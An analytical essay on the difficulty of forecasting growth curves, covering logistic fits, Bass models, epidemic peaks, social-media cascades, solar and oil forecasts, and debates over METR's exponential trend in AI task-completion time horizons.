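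Traffic is also a poor measure of value. In 2000, American mobile phone companies earned about $49 billion, while internet connections brought in less than $25 billion. Yet mobile calls came to about 1,500 terabytes a month, compared with 20,000 to 35,000 on the internet backbones. A terabyte of mobile calls therefore brought in at least 25 times as much as a terabyte of internet traffic. A forecaster who expected revenue to follow traffic would have greatly overestimated internet revenue.

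The number of scientific papers is closer to a measure of what people do with information, and it grows more slowly than the number of machines. *What Next?*, an essay on research goals in computing, estimated that the field's literature grew about 15 percent a year, doubling every five years, while the underlying technology doubled every 18 months. Even 15 percent growth cannot last long. After 50 years, the field would be publishing about a thousand times as many papers a year. Unless each researcher wrote far more, it would also need about a thousand times as many researchers, and before long it would need more people than there are. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that the growth of scientific literature as a whole must also slow.

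Economic effects can take longer still. Odlyzko noted that, apart from the web and browsers, new products and services still needed about a decade to spread widely. In the same 1998 publication that spread the 100-day claim, the Commerce Department acknowledged there was little direct evidence that information technology had produced large productivity gains in many other industries. It compared computers with electricity. The first power station opened in 1882, and electricity took another 50 years to reach 80 percent of American factories and households. Factories at first used it mainly for lighting, and production changed fundamentally only after owners replaced the old shafts and belts with electric motors and reorganised the work.

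## Can early data show when growth will speed up or level off?

Early measurements on an S-curve show how fast something is growing but very little about where it will stop. In the logistic equation, growth slows from its initial rate r to r(1 − W/K), and the factor (1 − W/K) stays close to 1 while the size W is small compared with the limit K.

Suppose two products start at size 1 and at first double every year. The first has a limit of 100 and the second a limit of 1,000. At size 5, the first is growing at 0.95r and the second at 0.995r.

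| Year | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

If each count has a typical error of 5 percent, a growth rate calculated from two counts a year apart will typically be wrong by about 7 percentage points. At size 5, that error is more than twice the gap between the two products' growth rates.

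A forecaster who knew r exactly could calculate the limit from the current growth rate, g:

K = W ÷ (1 − g/r)

For the second product at size 5, g is 99.5 percent of r, which gives the correct limit of 1,000. A measurement of 98.5 percent would give a limit of 333, and one of 100.5 percent would give no limit. Halfway up the curve, at size 50 with a true limit of 100, the same error of one percentage point moves the estimate only to 98 or 102.

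### Curves that match until halfway

Even perfect data may not reveal the limit. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the equation for an S-curve as

dW/dt = r × H(W) × W

where H is the damping, a factor that falls from 1 at the start to zero at the limit. In the logistic equation it falls in a straight line from the beginning. In one of their examples it stays at 1 until the quantity reaches half its limit, and only then begins to fall. Growth is exactly exponential up to that point, so curves with limits of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5. An infinite number of error-free measurements below 0.5 could not tell them apart.

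Even data up to the inflection point don't always show where growth will level off. Another set of their curves follows the same logistic path up to a shared inflection point at 0.5, then slows at different rates toward limits ranging from 0.67 to 1.

### The turning point that stays in the present

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cases so far. Until the epidemic reached its real inflection point, the fitted curves kept placing that point close to the date of the forecast. Someone who updated the forecast every day would have repeatedly announced that the epidemic was just reaching its turning point.

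This happens because early estimates of the limit tend towards about twice the current level. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its limit, so these estimates place it near the present. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a limit estimated before the inflection point as a minimum. But if damping is strong at the start and weaker later, the estimate may be a maximum, so applying this rule requires some knowledge of what slows the growth.

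Three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve's three parameters, but small errors in early measurements can change the estimated limit a lot. In years 0, 2 and 4, the product with a limit of 1,000 has sizes of 1, 3.988 and 15.764, and a logistic curve through those points has a limit of about 1,000. If the forecaster rounds the sizes to 1, 3.99 and 15.76, the estimated limit falls to about 880. If the forecaster rounds them to 1, 4 and 16, the points lie on a pure exponential, which has no limit.

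Curve-fitting software will usually estimate a limit to growth even from early data, sometimes with a narrow error range. That range depends on the growth being logistic, which early data can't confirm. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty" and give the example of two simulated epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differ between the two epidemics, yet the case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Most early cases come from the small group, so they reveal little about the large one. Early sales of a new product also reveal little about later sales if the first buyers are unlike everyone else.

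Trying many curves and choosing the one that fits best doesn't solve this. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, identified 29 models that the literature recommended and tested them on simulated data. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the best one, so they combined forecasts. An average protects against picking one very bad model, but it will still be too low if most of the models underestimate the limit.

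### How large are the errors?

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated limit was within 20 percent of the true limit, with 90 percent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same rule with 95 percent confidence. A forecaster can apply the rule only after deciding that the data cover at least half the curve, which requires an estimate of the limit.

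Modis, who had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 curves to historical data, warned that every fitting program tends to put the limit too low. To compensate, he made several fits with different weights on the data and kept the highest limit. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He attributed the error to bad luck because it was within his expected range, but it was also in the direction of the bias he had warned about. Past data can change too. When he updated his curve for American AIDS victims after ten years, some of the old figures had changed by up to 80 percent.

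The Bass model has similar problems. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that the model's estimate of market size is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. In data on twelve innovations, each 10 percent rise in observed adoption raised the estimated market size by about 5 percent and lowered the estimated strength of imitation by about 10 percent.

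They found about the same drift in simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so the drift can occur even when the model is correct. In realistic conditions, the method could underestimate both market size and outside influence, p, by 20 percent, and overestimate imitation, q, by 30 percent. For a product with p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, those errors in p and q would move the forecast sales peak from year 12.4 to year 10.3. Adding parameters made the drift worse for six innovations.

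The direction of the drift varies. A later study, *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, used simulations and 12 real data sets. It found that estimated imitation rose with more data when the adoption curve had a longer tail than the Bass model allows. A forecaster therefore can't correct every estimate by adding a fixed percentage.

The errors are much larger at the start of the curve. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 logistic curves with a little noise and fitted each one when growth had reached only 5 percent of the limit. A method matched to the type of noise gave a median estimate of 0.4 times the true limit. A common alternative, nonlinear least squares, had a better median of 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true limit. The downward bias lasted until 30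 to 40 percent of the curve was visible. The matched method's estimates of the growth rate were about right throughout.

### Will an epidemic peak at all?

A lockdown can end an epidemic or merely slow it, and for a while the two look alike. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled people who enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p. After some time, a fraction p/(p + q) of the uninfected population remains exposed, and cases grow at a daily rate of

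βp/(p + q) − u

where β is the rate of infection and u is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The epidemic shrinks if this number is negative.

In their simulated example, β is 0.425, q is 0.062, u is 0.021 and p is 0.007. The doubling time lengthens from 1.7 days to about 31 days, but cases keep growing until few people are left to infect. If p were 0.003, cases would peak after about three months. Ten days into the lockdown, cases would be growing by 21.4 percent a day with the higher p and 21.0 percent with the lower. Growth slows in both scenarios, so a slowdown alone doesn't show that the lockdown will succeed.

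Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020 and found a 26 percent chance that confinement would bring about a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast assumed that the existing measures would continue, but Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't make the forecast wrong. Regional forecasts were most spread out where the lockdown was close to the threshold between success and failure.

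Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Even with error-free simulated cases, data from the growth phase still fit very different futures, and adding more days did not always narrow the range. After the peak in Spain, forecasts of when active cases would fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

*Parametrization Model Motivated from Physical Processes for Studying the Spread of COVID-19* (2020) fitted a three-parameter curve to data from Greece and other countries, and concluded that predictions could not be accurate before the turning point but were good near it or just after. Castro's fits to Spanish data support this only for the short term, since the real figures departed from the most likely forecast within about two weeks.

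### Looking for a takeoff from below

To predict a takeoff while a network is still below critical mass, forecasters need to know the thresholds of people who haven't joined yet, as in Granovetter's crowds, rather than how growth slows near the limit of an S-curve.

Suppose that in each of two towns, 30 people install a new app without any encouragement, and nobody else does. In the first town, another 200 residents would install it if it had 35 users there. In the second, nobody else would install it until it had 300. So far, the two towns' records are identical. But if five more users move into each town, the app spreads to at least 235 people in the first and stays at 35 in the second.

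*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) found this kind of threshold in simulations where a committed minority promotes a new convention. Adoption was negligible when the minority was below the threshold and rose steeply once it was above. Results from small minorities alone would have given little sign of how close they were to the threshold.

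### Predicting popularity online

Online sharing offers far more data than product launches, so it is a good test of how much anyone can predict. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often people would retweet a link before anyone had done so. They trained their models on three weeks of tweets from February 2015 and tested them on the following week. The full data set contained 852 million tweets.

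| Information used | Variation in retweets explained |
|---|---|
| The link's content, topic and past success | Under 5% |
| Basic facts about the user, such as follower numbers | Nearly 20% |
| All information, including the user's past success | 42% |
| All information, only tweets with complete records | 48% |

Predictions based only on the user's average number of past retweets were almost as accurate as those that used everything combined. Martin and colleagues concluded that much of the remaining variation was probably chance, though they could not rule out that some missing information would help. In their simulation of sharing among 7 million users, knowing exactly how appealing each item was made predictions much better in some cases, but small errors in that knowledge reduced the accuracy considerably.

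Predictions improve once sharing has begun. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 Facebook photos that people had reshared at least five times. About half reached ten reshares, so guessing which ones would do so would be right 50 percent of the time. Their model was right 79.5 percent of the time. It was right 78 percent of the time using only the speed and timing of the first five reshares, compared with 56 percent using only the photo's content and caption.

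Accuracy rose with size, so the next doubling was easier to predict at 25 reshares than at five. Cheng and colleagues found no early point at which a forecaster would already have most of the useful information, because accuracy kept improving steadily with each extra reshare. Accuracy was above 80 percent for photos from the pages of companies and celebrities, and just under 70 percent for photos from individuals.

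Despite this success, the final size remains very uncertain. About half of the cascades that reach any given size go on to double, so only about one in 1,000 of those with five reshares will double ten times and pass 5,000. Cheng's method can make new forecasts as such a cascade grows, but that is much easier than identifying it at the beginning.

*SEISMIC* (2015) predicted a tweet's final number of retweets from the timing of the first ones. Its median error was 25 percent after ten minutes and 15 percent after an hour, but for one tweet in 20, the error after an hour was still more than 62 percent. Tweets fade quickly, so an hour may cover much of a tweet's life. An equally good forecast for a household product might require several years of sales.

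The final structure of a cascade also becomes predictable fairly late. *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow* (2026) predicted the final value of one measure of network structure to within 20 percent for more than 80 percent of cascades, but only after 50 to 60 percent of participants had joined.

### What improves a forecast?

Knowing the limit helps most directly in predicting when growth will level off. In a school of 500 pupils, a rumour that ten pupils know and that initially doubles every day will reach half the school in about 5.6 days if it follows the logistic curve. If only 250 pupils would ever listen, it would reach half of them about a day earlier. As with the hospital beds, misjudging the limit by a factor of two moves the date by only about one doubling time, although here it also doubles or halves the predicted final total. The number of possible users is only a maximum,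 and growth can stop well below it, as hybrid corn did in Louisiana, where it levelled off at 53 percent of the acreage.

Knowing the growth rate reduces the bias in the estimated limit. Sandberg and colleagues generated five noisy points from a logistic curve with a limit of 1, all from before the inflection point. Over 500 trials, the average estimate of the limit was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the standard deviation of the estimates rose from 0.14 to 0.19, so a single forecast was typically off by about the same amount in both cases. The test was also rather easy, because the method assumed that the limit lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

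Wagenvoort reduced the bias by simulation. The procedure fits a curve, generates artificial data with the same growth rate and noise, measures how far fits to those data underestimate the limit, and raises the original estimate accordingly. At 5 percent of the curve, this moved the median estimate from 0.4 to about 1 times the true limit, though the middle half of the estimates still ranged from 0.6 to 1.25. The method works only if the forecaster has the right curve and noise model.

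Data from similar cases can supply some of the information missing from one short series. Golder and Tellis used data on past products to predict takeoffs. Wagenvoort forecast whole growth curves, using 120 mature technologies to choose a common shape for the S-curve and plausible ranges for growth and noise. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its final level were typically within a factor of two of the later figures, sometimes many decades ahead.

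All 120 technologies had reached at least 80 percent of their estimated limits, so the result applies to technologies that succeeded and may be too optimistic for new ones. The common shape also came from the complete histories, including the years the forecasts were supposed to predict. Wagenvoort found the forecasts somewhat overconfident about high outcomes and widened their ranges before applying the method to solar and wind power.

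| | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the final level already reached, median | 2.2% | 43% |
| Share already reached, 90% range | 0.3–14% | 12–63% |
| Energy in 2050, median (thousand terawatt-hours a year) | 80 | 5 |
| Energy in 2050, 90% range | 13–470 | 4–17 |

Solar growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, while wind growth has begun to slow. The top of the forecast range for solar is therefore about 36 times the bottom, compared with about four times for wind. Using 120 completed growth curves could not make up for the lack of a clear slowdown in the solar data.

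Measuring how individuals respond to each other can help forecast a takeoff before it begins. Baumann and Starnini did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), using 1,000 software agents run by a large language model, an AI system that generates text. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. They first questioned single agents, 200 times for each combination of number of contacts and number who had shared, and used the answers to predict what a whole network would do.

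As the number of initial sharers increased on one sparse network, the reach of a post supporting gun rights jumped from 1.6 percent of the agents to about 73 percent, while three other posts spread more gradually. This difference came from the agents' individual answers. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time if it was the gun post and at most 23 percent of the time if it was one of the others. Predictions based on these answers closely matched the full simulations, including the points where posts took off, although two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

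The measurements had to include the number of an agent's contacts who had shared a post as well as the percentage. When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. A model that used only the average response to each percentage of contacts missed the gun post's jump and showed the remaining posts taking off too early on the other networks.

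These agents had no memory and received no information beyond the prompt, so the researchers could measure everything that affected their decisions. Human buyers also respond to prices, habits and rumours, and can't answer the same question 200 times as if it were new. Researchers could ask people how many of their friends would have to join a network before they did, but the answers might not match what people later do.

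## How have forecasts of fast-growing quantities turned out?

In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied that capacity would double about every six years, but it doubled about every two.

### Solar power

The IEA updates its projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about forecasters who predicted too early that S-curves would flatten, describes how the IEA projected in one edition after another that solar installations would level off or even fall. Instead, deployment kept growing at about the same rate.

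If yearly installations stay constant, total capacity rises in a straight line. The 2009 projection implied an average of only 10.5 gigawatts of installations a year, but the world installed about 75 gigawatts in 2016. The IEA's modellers had computers and did not rely on intuition like the people in the savings experiments, but their main scenario assumed that governments would add no new policies. The IEA has always said that such scenarios are not forecasts, though many readers used them that way. Modellers can correct an assumption that is wrong in the same direction year after year.

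Projections of solar costs also underestimated how fast they would fall. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of the annual decline between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, a 2.6 percent annual decline makes panels 23 percent cheaper, while a 15 percent annual decline makes them 80 percent cheaper.

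United Nations projections of birth rates were wrong in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten shows the UN repeatedly predicting that a steady decline would level off in countries where it then continued.

### Peak oil

In 1956, the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert applied a bell-shaped curve to oil production. If the total oil extracted follows a logistic curve over time, yearly production peaks when half the recoverable oil is gone.

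Hubbert forecast that US oil production would peak in about 1965 if the country had 150 billion barrels in total, and in about 1970 if it had 200 billion. It peaked in 1970, which made the method famous. His forecast for the world was much less accurate. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and expected production to peak in about 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year. By 2000 the world was producing roughly twice that much, and output was still rising.

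Other geologists proposed later dates for the peak in oil production. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote in 1998 that world production would start to decline before 2010, and Kenneth Deffeyes predicted that it would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. World production in 2019 was well above its 2005 level.

Supporters of these forecasts reply that they were about conventional crude oil, whose production did grow very little after the mid-2000s. Most of the later increase came from other sources, such as shale. But the forecasters had warned of an overall shortage, and oil from shale relieves a shortage as much as any other oil. American production followed Hubbert's curve downwards until 2008, then rose as companies learned to extract oil from shale, and passed its 1970 record in 2018. Hubbert had assumed a fixed saturation level, but the amount of recoverable oil depends on prices and technology.

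### Facebook as an epidemic

In January 2014 two Princeton doctoral students, John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler, predicted that Facebook would lose 80 percent of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. They adapted a standard model of epidemics, in which people catch a disease from each other and later recover. In their version, people also "catch" the decision to leave:

dI/dt = βIS/N − νIR/N

I is the number of users, S is the number of people who have not joined, R is the number who have left, and N is the total. The constants β and ν set how fast people join and leave. The last term is the rate at which people leave, and it stays above zero as long as there are both users and former users. The model therefore predicts that every network with at least one former user will eventually empty, and the data affect only the predicted date.

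Cannarella and Spechler fitted a model to Google searches for each network's name, which they used as a measure of its users. The model matched the rise and fall of searches for MySpace, and because searches for Facebook had begun to fall, it predicted that Facebook would lose users too. But Facebook grew from 1.2 billion monthly users at the end of 2013 to 2.1 billion at the end of 2017. The searches probably fell because people were opening the app on their phones instead of typing the name into Google. Facebook's data scientists replied with a parody that used the same kind of evidence to predict that Princeton would have no students by 2021.

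MySpace was also a poor test of the model. It had already collapsed when the students chose it, so a model in which every network collapses was likely to fit.

### Growth that did not last

AT&T launched the Picturephone, a video telephone, as a commercial service in 1970, and its managers expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. The number never exceeded a few hundred, and AT&T gave up on the service during the 1970s. Buyers had almost nobody to call, which is the start-up problem that Rohlfs analysed. The managers had no past growth to extrapolate from because the network did not exist yet when they made their forecast.

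Registered accounts in the virtual world Second Life rose from one million to several million between late 2006 and early 2007. In April 2007 the research firm Gartner forecast that 80 percent of active internet users would have a "second life" in some virtual world by the end of 2011. In 2013 Second Life had about a million monthly users, although people had created some 36 million accounts. The number of accounts rises when people join but doesn't fall when they leave, so it can keep growing after the number of users has stopped growing. Gartner's forecast also covered other virtual worlds, and it would look more accurate if online games counted, but far fewer than 80 percent of internet users adopted anything like Second Life.

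The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days is another example, since it projected a short burst of growth years into the future.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-documented current dispute over an exponential trend concerns AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task that a system is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert.

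METR has several skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on every task. The system's chance of success, p, falls as the human working time, t, gets longer, and METR fits the equation

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where α and β differ between systems. At a 50 percent chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). This is a logistic curve too, but it describes success on harder and harder tasks at one moment and says nothing about growth over time.

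A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish much faster. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

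In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The best horizon was then about an hour and a working month is about 167 hours, so reaching a month would take 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at that rate.

### An S-curve through the same data

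In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani questioned whether METR's data supported an exponential in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this curve progress had already begun to slow.

The leading models released just before and after that date, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. The inflection point is at half the limit, so the fitted limit must have been between three and four hours.

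The two fits disagree largely because they measure error differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted a straight line to its logarithm. Suppose a curve doubles GPT-4's true horizon of 5.4 minutes and overestimates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by about 10 percent. The error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about 17 minutes and the error for GPT-4 is 5.4 minutes, so the first counts more in Ge and colleagues' fit, but the second counts more in METR's because it is proportionally larger.

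| Model | Measured horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 29 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 190 minutes | 289 | 0.02 |

If errors are measured in minutes, the small miss on the recent model counts ten times as much as the large miss on GPT-4. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on models released since late 2024, whose horizons rose roughly in a straight line. The miss on GPT-4 counts over 50 times as much as the recent one if errors are measured in doublings. METR's line gives a 2019 model with a horizon of seconds as much weight as the latest model, so a recent slowdown would hardly change the line.

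The uncertainty in the measurements favours METR's choice. Its error range was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so both estimates are uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. A fit that minimises squared error in minutes treats the second estimate as if it were as precise, in minutes, as the first.

Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they noted that the two are not directly comparable. The S-curve was fitted to minimize that error and has one more parameter than the exponential.

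They also offered a theory of why progress might look exponential and then stop. In their model, an AI system's capability is the strength of the underlying language model multiplied by the benefit it gets from "reasoning", in which it works through a problem in steps before answering, and each factor follows its own S-curve. When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates roughly add up, so a new technology can keep the total growing after an older one has levelled off, but exponential growth ends if breakthroughs stop. They proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off.

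In this second model, the underlying language models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The theory is reasonable, and airspeed records followed a similar path. Astral Codex Ten describes how propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved the record until it stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But neither the theory nor the 15 data points can be used to predict when the next breakthrough will come. Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They also wrote that continued exponential improvement was plausible too.

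METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown, and without one the data can't pin down a limit.

### What later models did

The S-curve failed almost at once. In December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR published an estimate of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a limit of three to four hours. Astral Codex Ten reports that the next model released after the analysis landed far above the curve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the limit.

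METR (2026) revised its estimates in January with a larger set of tasks. The table shows the horizon's doubling time over different periods. The revised figure for the period since 2019 still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.

| Period | Old tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

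The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Growth appears super-exponential in the revised figures, in which case METR's forecast of a steady seven-month doubling would have been too low. But changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent. The data are also least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

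By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could already do most of the tasks. In November it published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used tests of public models to look for signs that AI could speed up AI research.

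*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for two figures from the update: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour in February 2025, it would have reached about eight hours by November 2026. A working week is five times as long, so the exponential forecast was also too low, though by much less than the S-curve. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

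Individual forecasters erred in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) revisits arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling and could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

Cotra, who now works at METR, then made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. One surprising measurement, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, had raised the forecast by a factor of four. If the horizon in November was about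 a working week, the first forecast was low but close to its stated range, and the revised one looks too high with a month left in the year.

### What does the horizon measure?

Even if the trend is exponential, each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task (t) makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

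The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a four-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the flat region, the curve was close to METR's straight line, and the new estimates predicted success better on data they had not been fitted to.

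Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their result affects how to interpret the shortest doubling times. METR put the horizon of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at between five and nine minutes, which is inside the flat region. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 was therefore easy to achieve, and the 89-day doubling time probably overstates how fast the underlying ability improved. By the same argument, the later increases, from about an hour to a working week, are more impressive than the earlier ones.

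The times people take to complete tasks are another source of error. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

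Doubling times are more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR timed more skilled people on harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

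The strongest objection is that METR's tasks must be self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. Naam uses an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent.

| Source of the forecast | Compared with OpenAI's figure | Compared with Google's figure |
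|---|---|---|
| Estimates for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |
| Estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours, which puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's at about nine. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

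The *AI 2027* horizons in this comparison come from the scenario itself. The other long horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, so part of their gap may come from converting that score into a horizon. METR measured none of these long horizons. The 80 percent rule can also make a horizon very short. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees assign are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete, no system can reach 80 percent. METR's tasks have passed quality checks that remove most such tasks.

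Some gap certainly exists. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, and METR found a similar weakness in its November update. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

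For a forecaster, the growth rate on real work matters more than the size of the gap. If performance on real work were 33 times behind but followed the same trend, doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach today's benchmark level after five doublings, or in about a year and a half. If it grows more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay could be much longer. Four months of data from one company are not enough to settle this.

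### How long do trends last?

Astral Codex Ten recommends a default for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. Lindy's law holds that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the simplest version, a trend that is a years old has a chance of

a ÷ (a + s)

of continuing for at least another s years. The essay dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. It then has a 50 percent chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two.

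The formula's answer depends on when the trend began. METR's doubling times suggest that the growth rate changed around 2023 or 2024. If the current trend began with a change two years ago, the formula would give an even chance of another change within two years. It also assumes that the forecaster comes across the trend at a random moment, but people usually hear about a trend only after it has become remarkable, which may be close to its end.

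### Error rates instead of anecdotes

Most of these cases are famous because the forecast failed. Astral Codex Ten's solar and birth-rate examples come from what it calls a "Hall Of Fame" of misidentified S-curves, which by design excludes those identified correctly. People rarely retell the many dull, correct forecasts that a product's sales would flatten. To learn which error is more common, researchers need to collect forecasts first and check the outcomes afterwards.

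In 2002, Richard Albright checked the outcomes of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half had arrived in time. In computing and communications, about 80 percent had, which Albright attributed to long, steady trends in cost and performance. Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts who made forecasts about politics and economics over nearly two decades, and reported in 2005 that simple rules for extending recent trends did as well as the experts or better.

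Extrapolation has also done better than judgement at forecasting technology costs. In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2019 energy costs with the actual figures. Statistical models based on past data came closer than panels of experts, but almost every method underestimated how quickly costs would fall. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies. The most accurate formula assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A formula that assumed a fixed percentage fall each year, which is exponential decline, was almost as accurate.

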